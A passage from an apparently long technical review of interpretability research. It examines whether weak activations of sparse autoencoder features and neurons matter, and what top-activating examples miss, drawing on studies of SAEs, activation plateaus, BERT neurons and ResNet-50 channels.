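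Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 features of this kind in each SAE, and at most 2.6% of them had a match in another run. They make up only about 1% of all features, but they dominate lists of important features because removing one breaks the cancellation, which can do a lot of damage. In five of the ten models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 features whose removal did the most harm had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

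The type of SAE made a large difference to how many of the top 50 had a match:

| Type of SAE | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 5.5% | 10% | 80.5% |
| JumpReLU | 11.5% | 12% | 76% |
| Gated | 11% | 86% | 79% |
| L1 penalty | 100% | 98.5% | 97% |
| *Variance along the main direction* | *97%* | *96%* | *78%* |

The penalty that causes shrinkage also makes these features more reproducible. In the example above, it would favour the single feature with an activation of 10 over the two features with a total of 14.1. When Delisle and Tan added a magnitude penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2, the share of top features with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Researchers who choose TopK or JumpReLU to avoid shrinkage may therefore get strong activations that another run would not reproduce.

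Massive activations also affect which ordinary features can fire. On the tokens where they occur, TopK SAEs for three of the models filled about 63 of their 64 active-feature slots with features at least slightly aligned with the main direction. That left about one slot for all other features, so almost all of them had to be zero on those tokens, whatever the text was about.

As a remedy, Delisle and Tan remove the main direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. But the share across all features stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain only part of the difference between runs.

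### Rounding small activations to zero

If the SAE produces many of the weak activations, researchers could delete them. Templeton and colleagues improved specificity by rounding weak activations to zero, which amounts to adding something like a JumpReLU threshold after training. They give no figures for the improvement or for the small loss in reconstruction quality. Rajamanoharan and colleagues similarly suggest that removing the many weak activations in ordinary SAEs might close part of the gap with gated SAEs.

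Some improvement in specificity is almost automatic, because rounding deletes the weak activations, which are most often wrong. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens, weakly on 600 and strongly on 400, and that 30% of the weak activations and 95% of the strong ones are correct. Deleting the weak activations raises the feature's specificity from 56% to 95%. But it also deletes 180 of the 560 correct activations, about a third, and reconstruction error might barely increase.

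Massive activations make reconstruction error an even less reliable guide. Suppose one direction accounts for 99.9% of a layer's variance, and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly. If rounding raises the unexplained share of the remaining variance from 20% to 40%, the unexplained share of the total rises only from 0.02% to 0.04%. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B were close to this example, explaining 99.96% of the total variance but leaving 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

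This problem probably affects the rounding result for Claude 3 Sonnet less. Templeton and colleagues report that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, and the figure would probably be much higher if a single direction dominated as it does in Qwen.

### Forcing activations to be zero or one

Quirke and colleagues removed gradation during training. Their binary SAEs select the k highest activations, as a TopK SAE does, and then replace each positive one with 1, so a feature contributes either its whole direction or nothing. Most of their experiments apply this to transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a component's output from its input.

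Giving features only one active level was meant to eliminate the kind of problem seen in an ordinary TopK feature from the small language model SmolLM2-135M. In the top seven deciles of its activation range, the feature fires inside docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside Python functions. In the lowest three, it fires on a wider range of text that isn't code. A feature with only one active level would have no low deciles where unrelated uses could go unnoticed.

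The designs were compared by scoring 100 features from each of four layers with the automated method of Paulo and colleagues. In the fuzzing test, binary features scored as well as or better than ordinary ones in every layer and at every value of k. But replacing part of the model with the binary version harmed the model's predictions more than replacing it with the ordinary version did.

Some features in the binary version also fired extremely often. One fired on more than half of all tokens and had no discernible meaning, whereas no ordinary feature fired on more than 10%. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature's score by how often it fired, the binary features lost their advantage and ordinary features scored slightly higher.

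A toy calculation shows how a few features can have this effect. Suppose 99 features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one fires on 50% of tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is about 0.90, but the average weighted by how often each feature fires is 0.57. The weighted average describes a typical activation rather than a typical feature, so it is the better guide to understanding all the activations on a given token, most of which come from common features.

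Binary activations can still be inconsistent. One randomly chosen feature with perfect scores fired on "search" and related words, but stayed off for some instances of the same words in the same passages. The scores didn't reflect this because the inactive examples were random texts, which seldom mention searching. An ordinary SAE might have given some of those instances weak activations, but here they get zero, the same as unrelated text.

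Quirke and colleagues suspect that the binary version moves the information from the low deciles into its very frequent features. They infer that polysemanticity may be "ineliminable", so that removing it in one place makes it appear in another, though they say they can't prove this. If they are right, researchers will never be able to break a model's states down completely into interpretable features.

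The experiment gives only limited support to that conclusion. Quirke and colleagues did not test whether the frequent features contain the same information as the low deciles, and the frequent features could have another source. Suppose a model stores a quantity from 0 to 7 as the length along one direction. Three binary features could encode it by contributing lengths of 1, 2 and 4. The feature that contributes 1 would be on for half of the values (1, 3, 5 and 7) and would look meaningless by itself. This would happen because intermediate activations are banned, not because the model is polysemantic.

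Their result also varied with the model. In a single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, binary features scored higher on fuzzing even after weighting by frequency, 0.80 to 0.66. One run is weak evidence, but it gives reason to doubt that the trade-off holds for every model.

A unit can also be polysemantic just because there are too few units. Bricken and colleagues consider four concepts, A to D, that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. The model has one neuron that can only be on or off. Their calculation gives the cross-entropy losses below, and the same setup gives the squared errors if the task is to reconstruct four values instead:

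| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.5 |

A language model trained on cross-entropy gets a lower loss with the polysemantic neuron, even though there is no superposition. For a binary SAE trained on squared error, the loss favors neither a polysemantic nor a monosemantic unit. In both cases, a polysemantic unit could appear even if A and B are perfectly separate concepts, so finding one doesn't show that they are inseparable.

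A different training method may also avoid the very frequent features. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) penalise features according to how often they fire across a batch of inputs, rather than fixing the number of active features per token. A feature that fires on a fraction p of the batch adds −p log₂ p to the penalty, so one that fires half the time adds 0.5 and one that fires 1% of the time adds 0.07. Another penalty discourages features from firing together. They report that this method avoids dense features and produces more interpretable features than the SAEs they compared it with.

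If so, the dense features that Quirke and colleagues found come at least partly from their training method. But the two groups trained and scored their features differently, so we can't compare the results directly. Cho and colleagues also found that rounding to 0 or 1 loses information, and they offer a version that combines several binary features into one graded value. This is much like the encoding of 0 to 7 above, except that the researchers know which features belong together.

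### Keeping only the signs

A related test removes gradation from the model's own coordinates. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) replaced every number in the final state of four language models with +1 or −1, according to its sign. This preserved 56–94% of the models' top-5 next-token accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right token is among the five most likely. When they shuffled the signs among the coordinates, accuracy fell to zero. They conclude that the signs encode content and the magnitudes encode confidence.

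The magnitudes matter more than this suggests. They are needed to pick out the 800 coordinates with the largest magnitudes, and using only those worked as well as using all the coordinates, or better.

The result also doesn't show that the strength of a feature is unimportant. If a state's coordinates follow a bell curve centred on zero, the state and its list of signs have a cosine of about 0.8, so the signs preserve most of the state's direction. They can also preserve the strength of a feature that is spread over many coordinates. Suppose a feature pushes 100 coordinates upwards, and everything else adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each. About 50 of the coordinates are positive with no push, about 69 with a push of 0.5, and about 84 with a push of 1. Nalagatla and colleagues' own concept detector similarly gives each token a graded score, the fraction of a concept's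 coordinates that have the expected sign.

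## Do weak activations change what the model does?

Bricken and colleagues argue that interpreting large activations correctly matters most because they affect a model's predictions more than small ones do. However, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the inputs with the highest activations account for only a small part of a neuron's total effect.

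### Removing the Arabic-script feature

To test what the Arabic-script feature does, Bricken and colleagues set it to zero throughout a passage and let the rest of the one-layer model run as usual. They compared two groups of passages, one with about half the activation of the other on the middle token. In both groups, removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script, more so where the feature had been more active. The only predictions that improved were for punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts.

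Half of a strong activation is still strong by the standards of most features. The comparison leaves out the tokens that barely activate the feature, three-quarters of which aren't in Arabic script.

The wider claim about large activations rests on a one-layer model, where features affect the logits almost in proportion to their activation. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they have only heuristic arguments for larger models, such as the many linear pathways from one layer to later ones. They add that the claim must hold for small enough activations, because a smooth response is approximately linear over a short enough range. But we don't know how short that range is, and the response within it could be almost flat.

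Even in a one-layer model, an effect on the logits can translate unevenly into better predictions. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. Suppose each unit of activation adds 1 to the log-odds of the correct token:

| Probability without the feature | Loss avoided at an activation of 1 | Loss avoided at an activation of 5 |
|---|---|---|
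| 0.1% | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Five times the activation gives almost five times the benefit when the correct token is otherwise unlikely, but less than twice the benefit when the model would give that token a 50% chance anyway, because the probability can't rise above 100%.

### Removing every channel of ResNet-50

Oikarinen and Weng measured the effects of activations across their whole range in the image classifier ResNet-50. They studied its channels, which are neurons that each produce a grid of activations, one for each position in the image. They set one channel at a time to zero and recorded how the network's output changed on the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

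They define a channel's impact on an image as

I = (ΔAcc − ΔL) / 2

Here ΔAcc is the change in accuracy that the channel causes on that image, as a share of the network's total accuracy. ΔL is the change in loss, as a share of the total loss. A positive impact means that the channel helps. They then rank the images by the channel's average activation and calculate its Top Impact:

TI(β) = (sum of |I| over the top fraction β of images) / (sum of |I| over all images)

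On average, the top 10% of images accounted for 31% of the impact, compared with 10% if every image were equally important. The top 0.2% accounted for 1.5%, and the top half accounted for 77%.

We can also use these figures to work out the impact of an average image in each part of the ranking:

| Images, ranked by activation | Share of total impact, all layers | Impact per image, first layer | Impact per image, last group of layers |
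|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| Next 1.8% | 8.7% | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| Next 8% | 21.2% | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Next 40% | 46.0% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Bottom half | 22.5% | 0.9 | 0.3 |

In the last two columns, a value of 1 is the average over all images. An image in the top 0.2% has about 32 times as much impact as one in the bottom half in the last group of layers, but less than twice as much in the first layer. The top 10% of images account for 39% of the impact in the last group of layers and 12% in the first layer. Impact is spread more evenly in the first layer probably because early channels detect things like edges, which occur in almost every photograph.

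The ranking may exaggerate the difference between layers. A channel that fires strongly at one small spot can have a low average over its grid, so some images that count as weak contain strong activations. This is more likely in the first layer, where the grids are much larger.

### One input or all of them together

Bricken and colleagues are talking about the effect of a single activation, while Oikarinen and Weng add up effects over a dataset. A strong activation can have much more effect than a weak one even if the weak ones have more effect in total. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens, and removing it changes the loss on each token by an amount proportional to the activation:

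| | Weak activations (0.5) | Strong activations (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 950 | 50 |
| Size of the change in loss on each token | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Total, ignoring direction | 9.5 | 5 |
| Tokens on which the feature helps | 60% | 100% |
| Net benefit | 1.9 | 5 |

Each strong activation has ten times the effect of a weak one, but weak activations have almost twice the total effect because they are far more common. This total is weighted in the same way as "contribution to expected value", but it uses the measured effect instead of the activation.

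The last two rows show why the direction of the effect matters. The weak activations help on 570 tokens and do harm on 380, so most of their effects cancel out, and the strong activations provide most of the net benefit. Top Impact ignores direction, so it counts random disturbances as impact along with useful contributions. The accuracy term makes this problem worse, because a tiny disturbance can change the network's answer on an image that it scores almost equally for two classes.

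"Weak" and "strong" mean slightly different things for a channel and an SAE feature. If a channel's average activation varies only between 4 and 6, an image in the bottom half of the ranking may still have an activation of 4.5, and setting that to zero is a large change. An SAE feature is zero on most tokens, so removing it there changes nothing. Arabic script is so rare that the Arabic-script feature can be active on at most 0.16% of tokens. Its top 0.2% of tokens would therefore account for all of its impact, whereas the top 0.2% of images account for 1.5% of the average ResNet-50 channel's impact.

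The ResNet-50 result is a good reason to study the full activation range of a unit that is active on most inputs. To test whether the same is true of SAE features, researchers would have to exclude tokens where the feature is inactive and track which effects help.

### Activation plateaus

The example above assumes that a weak activation has a proportionally small effect, but a deep network might suppress it almost completely. A network that computes with features in superposition needs some way to stop interference from building up across layers.

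In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) looked for this kind of error correction in GPT-2 Small. They rotated the model's state at an early layer towards a random direction without changing its length. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a randomly generated state instead of a real one, the probabilities began to change immediately. They call the flat region around a real state an activation plateau.

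Rotating a state by 40 degrees adds a perpendicular component 64% as long as the state. But GPT-2 Small's states have 768 dimensions, so a random push of that length typically moves the state by only about 2% of its length along any one feature's direction. (This figure is rough because Heimersheim and Mendel matched their random directions to the spread of real states.) The plateau therefore suggests that the network suppresses many tiny changes spread over its features, like those interference would produce. It is weaker evidence about a single feature at a tenth of its maximum, which may be a larger change along that feature's direction.

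Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved a model's state in small steps from one prompt to another. For example, they started from "The house at the end of the street was very" and ended at the same sentence with "in" in place of "very". The output hardly changed at first, then changed abruptly, then hardly changed again. They describe this as crossing the boundary between two stable regions.

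For two similar prompts, "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a fairly steady rate, so small changes do affect the output in some cases. However, Janiak and colleagues plotted each change as a share of the total difference between the two outputs, so a steady change could still be small.

The boundaries were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while untrained models showed an almost steady change. This suggests that models learn plateaus. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. Later experiments found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

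*Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to its MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that contain its neurons. The plateaus disappeared when the output of these blocks was held constant, but holding the output of the attention blocks constant made little difference. The plateaus became flatter with each layer, so no single layer produces them on its own.

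A toy calculation shows how small distortions can add up to a plateau. Suppose a state lies a fraction x of the way from one typical state to another, and each block moves it to 3x² − 2x³:

| Starting position | After one block | After two blocks | After three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
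| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.998 | 1.00 |

One block reduces a change of 0.3 by only about a quarter, but three blocks reduce it by almost nine-tenths.

This also explains why the argument about one-layer models may not extend to deeper ones. Bricken and colleagues studied features that describe neuron activations after the nonlinearity in the model's only MLP block, so no later MLP block can flatten the effect of a weak activation. In a deeper model, several MLP blocks follow most features.

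### Are plateaus shorter along feature directions?

If plateaus exist to correct interference, a push concentrated on one feature should end the plateau sooner than an equally long push spread over several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this with pairs of directions. One pair was a direction for wealth and one for gender, each found by averaging the differences between contrasting prompts. They measured how far they could push the state along each direction, and along mixtures of the two, before a late layer changed by a set amount.

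Let x and y be the amounts of the two directions in the push, each divided by the amount that would end the plateau on its own. They fitted the edge of the plateau with the equation

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, an equal mixture of the two directions reaches the end of the plateau at the same total length as either direction alone. If p is greater than 2, the mixture has to be longer, so the network is more sensitive to the individual directions than to the mixture. In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for directions from contrasting prompts and 2.19 for SAE features, compared with about 2 for random directions. The result for contrasting prompts also held in five other language models.

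This preference is fairly small. With p = 2.3, an equal mixture of two directions has to be only about 5% longer than a push along one of them. If the equation extends to more directions, a push spread equally over 100 would have to be about 35% longer. At p = 3, the same spread push would have to be more than twice as long.

The true preference may be stronger, because the tested directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found values of p between 3 and 3.4, which fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the tested directions had a cosine of about 0.8 with the true ones.

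They acknowledge that plateaus could reflect a general robustness unrelated to correcting interference. Their p compares different directions at the edge of the plateau, so it doesn't measure how the output changes as one feature rises from a tenth to half of its maximum.

Experiments that edit SAE features may not reproduce the plateaus. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) built artificial states out of SAE features and found no plateaus around them like those around real states. If an edit takes the model off its plateau, a weak activation could have more effect in the experiment than in ordinary text.

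### Turning features up and down

Changing a feature's strength is a more direct test. Jack Lindsey ran this test on a four-layer transformer and described it in Anthropic's April 2024 updates. For each SAE feature, he sampled tokens on which the feature was active, multiplied its activation by 0 or 2, and measured how much the model's loss increased. He compared the results with other changes of the same size and concluded that the model's output depends on feature directions more than chance would predict.

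Lindsey averaged the results across activations of different strengths. Multiplying by 0 or 2 changes an activation of 0.5 by 0.5 and an activation of 5 by 5. The average could therefore come mostly from the strong activations, even if most activations in the sample were weak.

The comparison also depends on the choice of random directions. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) used random directions that better matched the model's real states. SAE directions then had more effect than the random ones in some cases and less in others, depending on the type of SAE and how many features it used per token. Directions from SAEs that used fewer features had more effect. This result also made Heimersheim less confident in his earlier finding that GPT-2 is especially sensitive to pushes towards other real states.

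An activation's effect on the output depends on its strength and on how later layers use it. For a small change, the effect of removing a feature is roughly its activation multiplied by the gradient, which is how much the output changes per unit of activation. An activation of 0.2 with a gradient of 10 has an effect of 2, while an activation of 5 with a gradient of 0.1 has an effect of 0.5. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues argue in *Features that Make a Difference* that ordinary SAEs tend to neglect features with small activations and strong effects, because SAE training doesn't take those effects into account. Some of the most important weak activations may therefore be missing from the features researchers study.

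A feature can also be clearly active and have no effect on a particular answer. In its updates from May 2026, Anthropic describes two features that both fire on the word "green" and raise the logits of similar words. When researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other didn't change the answer. The second feature connects to later features for hexadecimal colour codes, and when researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing it changed the answer to the code for blue.

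A feature's effect is hard to predict from the text that activates it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each of ten groups by how likely they were to affect the answer to a given prompt. The features in each group looked similar, but only one affected the answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the top-activating examples, and 0.355 when it also saw the output tokens each feature promotes and the later features it connects to.

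Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, found a similar gap when they compared 90 SAEs, which they trained on three language models using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's interpretability with an automated test like the detection test of Paulo and colleagues. They also tested how well the features worked for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's state to change what it writes. Another language model judged whether the resulting text expressed the concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

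The SAEs' interpretability and steering scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of about 0.30. Of two SAEs picked at random, the more interpretable one is better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, but close to zero or slightly negative among those with 520 or more. When Wang and colleagues selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, steering improved, but the correlation with interpretability disappeared.

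These results don't show how the output changes at low strengths, because Wang and colleagues scored each feature only at the best of six strengths, which they chose using part of the data. A feature that steers well only at a very high strength could get the same score as one that works at a low strength. But the weak correlation suggests that whether we can interpret an activation is a poor guide to whether it matters.

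Quirke and colleagues found that activations can be hard to interpret and still affect a model's predictions. They sorted the features of a binary transcoder into groups by interpretability, with about the same number of activations in each group, and removed one group at a time. Almost every group had the same effect on the model's loss, except for two highly interpretable groups that had a larger effect. Binary features have no weak activations, so the experiment didn't test whether weak activations matter.

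### Removing only the weak activations

The obvious experiment is to remove an SAE feature's weak activations, leave its strong ones alone, and measure how the model's predictions change. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Templeton and colleagues rounded weak activations to zero, but they reported the effect on specificity and reconstruction, not on the model's predictions.

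Haider and colleagues come closest with their experiments on separate bands of activation. They chose neurons that activate strongly for a concept, such as sports news, and set them to zero only when their activations fell within that concept's band. For comparison, they set the same neurons to zero on every input. The table shows the results for news topics in Llama-3.2-3B, where perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text:

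| | No change | Whole neurons removed | Only the concept's band removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy on the chosen topic | – | 93 points | 94 points |
| Fall in accuracy on the other topics | – | 66 points | 48 points |
| Perplexity | 7.0 | 12.8 | 8.0 |

Removing only the activations in the band damaged the chosen topic as much as removing all of them, and damaged everything else less. Part of this advantage comes simply from changing fewer activations. But the activations outside the band were also useful, since removing them too caused further damage to everything else. Haider and colleagues report the same pattern for SAE features.

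However, the bands cover almost all of a neuron's activations for the chosen concept, and the researchers picked the neurons because those activations were strong, so the bands aren't the low range. We also can't tell how much of the further damage came from weak activations, because those outside a band can be higher or lower than those inside it.

Setting weak activations to zero would also not show whether their exact strengths matter. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes an edit that could help answer this, which replaces each activation below a threshold with the average of those below it, and each activation above the threshold with the average of those above. If researchers edited only the activations below the threshold in an SAE feature, they would keep the typical effect of its weak activations but remove the differences between them. Comparing this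 with setting the same activations to zero would show whether the model uses those differences or only the fact that the feature is slightly active.

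## What is missed by reading only the top-activating examples?

MILAN, a program that labels neurons in image models, uses only the 15 images that activate a neuron most. In ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng found that those images account for about 0.3% of a channel's effect on the network's output. A label based on them may fit all 15 images and still miss most of what the channel does. It may not even describe the channel's strong activations in general, because which images activate the channel most depends on the dataset.

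### The pattern changes with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most activate individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. The strongest examples for neuron 221 from the website Quora were questions about what particular songs mean. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, such as a battle, and those from a collection of novels were about characters taking things out of pockets and bags. Each set of examples suggests a clear but different label for the same neuron.

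To find out how common this is, the researchers collected the ten top-activating sentences for each of 25 random neurons and 33 random directions, each time from one of four datasets. They mixed these with 29 sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators examined each set without knowing which kind it was. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of those made up of random sentences. The annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the datasets.

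The ten strongest examples for a randomly chosen direction had something in common as often as the ten strongest for a neuron, even though we have no reason to think the model uses the random direction. A clear pattern in ten examples is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a direction to represent anything.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion by the geometry of BERT's states. Each dataset occupies its own region, and a linear classifier could tell most of the datasets apart. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours with something in common. In a toy version with two coordinates, questions about songs lie around (5, 2), at the edge of the Quora region, and sentences about dated events around (5, −6), at the edge of the Wikipedia region. A neuron whose activation equals the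 first coordinate has an activation of about 5 for both groups, although they are far apart and the coordinate represents neither songs nor dates.

A few unusual sentences also appear on many lists. One question about a line in a rap song was among the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 56 neurons. The 1% of Quora sentences that lay furthest from the others filled 48% of the top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed them.

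Some of BERT's neurons have a consistent meaning that shows up across their whole range of activations but not in their top ten examples. The researchers divided each dataset into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each fifth. In any one dataset, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the fifths for between 23% and 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four datasets, so someone who used a single dataset would have found more than ten times as many apparent relationships. Still, 1.9% is far above chance, which would be about one in 13 million if the datasets were independent.

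Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Pooling the datasets into one doesn't have the same effect. In 62% of the comparisons between two datasets, the ranges of their top-ten activations did not overlap, so all ten of the strongest examples in a combined list would have come from one dataset.

The interpretability illusion seen in BERT's neurons may be weaker for SAE features. SAE features are usually easier to interpret than random directions, while BERT's neurons, which are almost never zero, were not. But a feature's strongest examples still depend on which text the researcher used.

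### A second concept lower in the range

A neuron can also respond to different subjects at different activation levels. Oikarinen and Weng divided the activations of neuron 136, a channel in the last group of layers in ResNet-50, into eight equal intervals from zero to the maximum and identified the ImageNet categories of the images in each interval. The strongest activations came from snow and skiing, and the lower ones from dog-like animals. The two subjects may be somewhat related, because ImageNet has a category for dog sleds, but labels based on the strongest images mention only the snow. Neuron 140 is a milder case. It responds to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds at different levels.

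The invented feature below shows how unrepresentative the strongest examples can be. It fires on 10,000 tokens, and its maximum is 10.

| Activation | Tokens about skiing | Tokens about dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 40 | 0 |
| 6–8 | 100 | 20 |
| 4–6 | 50 | 680 |
| 2–4 | 10 | 3,100 |
| 0–2 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 |

One feature fires mostly on tokens about dogs, but its 40 strongest examples are all about skiing. Anyone who read only those examples would be confident that this is a skiing feature, although skiing accounts for only 2% of the tokens on which it fires and about 7% of its total activation. If an engineer set the feature to zero to stop a model from talking about skiing, 98% of the affected tokens would be about dogs.

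How much of this a researcher finds out depends on how they choose the examples:

| Ten examples | Expected number about skiing | Expected number about dogs |
|---|---|---|
| The ten strongest | 10 | 0 |
| Ten at random from the active tokens | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| One from each decile | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| Ten at random, weighted by activation | 0.7 | 9.3 |
| Two from each of five equal intervals | 3.8 | 6.2 |

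Random sampling creates the opposite problem. About four times out of five, a random sample of ten has no examples about skiing. The same is true of a sample with one example from each decile, because the top decile covers everything from about 4 upwards and is mostly about dogs. Sampling from equal activation intervals is the most likely to reveal both subjects, but it makes skiing look much more common than it is, so a researcher who uses it should also report how many activations fall in each interval.

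A single-phrase label may be too broad, such as "outdoor activities", even when it is based on a good sample. PRISM (Kopf et al., 2025) allows several descriptions per feature. According to Haider and colleagues, it collects the inputs that activate a unit most, clusters them and has a language model summarise each cluster. This should help when unrelated concepts all activate a feature strongly. For the invented feature, however, clustering the 40 strongest examples could only split skiing into smaller topics, such as races and resorts. Several descriptions are useful here only if the examples also include weaker activations.

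*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* covers lower activations as well as the highest ones. It divides a neuron's activations into five ranges and finds a separate logical formula for each, such as "snow and not tree". Oikarinen and Weng object that this gives 15 concepts per neuron, which interact in complicated ways and are hard to understand.

### Explaining a neuron as a weighted sum

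Oikarinen and Weng's alternative is the linear explanation, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. It predicts the neuron's activation on an image x as

s(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ P(cᵢ | x)

Here P(cᵢ | x) is the probability that concept cᵢ is present in the image, and wᵢ is its weight. To find the weights, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. They estimate the probability of every candidate concept in every image, either from existing labels or with SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They calibrate SigLIP's scores on labelled images so that the scores behave like probabilities.
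2. They fit a linear regression that predicts the neuron's activation from these probabilities. The fit covers the whole activation range, and a penalty keeps most of the weights at zero.
3. They build a short explanation one concept at a time. At each step they try the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights and keep the one that improves the prediction most. They stop at ten concepts, or earlier if another concept would barely help.
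4. They test the explanation on images that they did not use in the earlier steps.

The explanation for neuron 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. Suppose it also included 0.65 × dog (an invented weight). The predicted activation would then be 2.60 for a picture that certainly shows skis, and 0.65 for either a picture that certainly shows a dog or one with a 25% chance of showing skis. Under a linear explanation, a weak activation can therefore mean either a doubtful case of a strongly weighted concept or a clear case of a weakly weighted one. A person can tell which by looking at the image, but not from the explanation and the activation alone.

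On new images, the SigLIP version's predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer. The version based on ImageNet's labels reached 0.29, and three older methods that give each neuron a single label reached 0.09 to 0.19. This is a large improvement, but a correlation of 0.38 corresponds to only about 14% of the variation. Part of the improvement must come from the choice of concepts, because the SigLIP version could use thousands of ordinary nouns as well as the labels.

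### Do concepts keep to separate ranges?

If snow always activated neuron 136 strongly and dogs always activated it weakly, we could tell them apart from the activation alone. Haider and colleagues argue that the ranges of different concepts overlap little in many language-model neurons, and an appendix to their paper lets us check the claim. For every pair of classes in a dataset, it gives the overlap between the neurons' activations on one class and on the other:

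| Model | Dataset | Overlap below 25% | Overlap above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Encyclopedia topics (14 classes) | 86% | 4% |
| BERT | Emotions (6) | 56% | 12% |
| BERT | News topics (4) | 52% | 13% |
| GPT-2 | Encyclopedia topics (14) | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-2 | Emotions (6) | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-2 | News topics (4) | 23% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Encyclopedia topics (14) | 27% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Emotions (6) | 4% | 42% |
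| Llama-3.2-3B | News topics (4) | 18% | 28% |

Low overlap between concepts is common in BERT but rare in Llama, where most pairs overlap substantially. This is probably because Haider and colleagues had fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 to classify texts but used Llama as it was, so Llama is the only one of the three that is still a general language model. Fine-tuning trains a model to separate the classes, and the researchers mostly studied the second-to-last layer, where we would expect the separation to be greatest.

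Pooling the classes from all the datasets raised the share of pairs in Llama with low overlap to 43%, probably because the pool includes pairs such as an emotional message and an encyclopedia article, which differ in style as well as subject. BERT's states separate datasets for the same reason. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily show that more concepts mean cleaner ranges.

Overlap between pairs is also a weak test when there are many concepts. Suppose a neuron responds to 14 equally common concepts, and its activations for each one follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, with neighbouring means 1 apart. Of the 91 pairs, 66 (73%) have means at least 3 apart and overlap by 13% or less, which looks even better than GPT-2's result on encyclopedia topics. But the best possible guess from a single activation would identify the right concept only 43% of the time, because almost every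 concept has close neighbours on both sides. That is much better than chance (7%), but the concepts clearly don't have ranges of their own.

Overlap between concepts is a bigger problem when their frequencies differ. If two concepts have mean activations of 5 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, their curves overlap by only 13%. Haider and colleagues assign each concept the range within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean, so the stronger concept gets the range from 2.5 to 7.5. That range also contains 31% of the weaker concept's activations. The stronger concept accounts for 76% of the activations in the range if the two are equally common, but only 3% if the weaker one is 100 times as common, as dogs might well be compared with snowmobiles in ordinary text.

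The researchers also read examples from different parts of the bands. One Llama neuron was strongly associated with science and technology news. At the average activation for that class, the stories were about computer chips. At the upper edge they leaned towards business, with subscription plans and mobile phone contracts, and at the lower edge towards sport and world affairs. This is closer to a gradual change of subject than to separate ranges, but the evidence is weak because a language model picked out the themes after the researchers had told it the class labels and which edge the examples came from.

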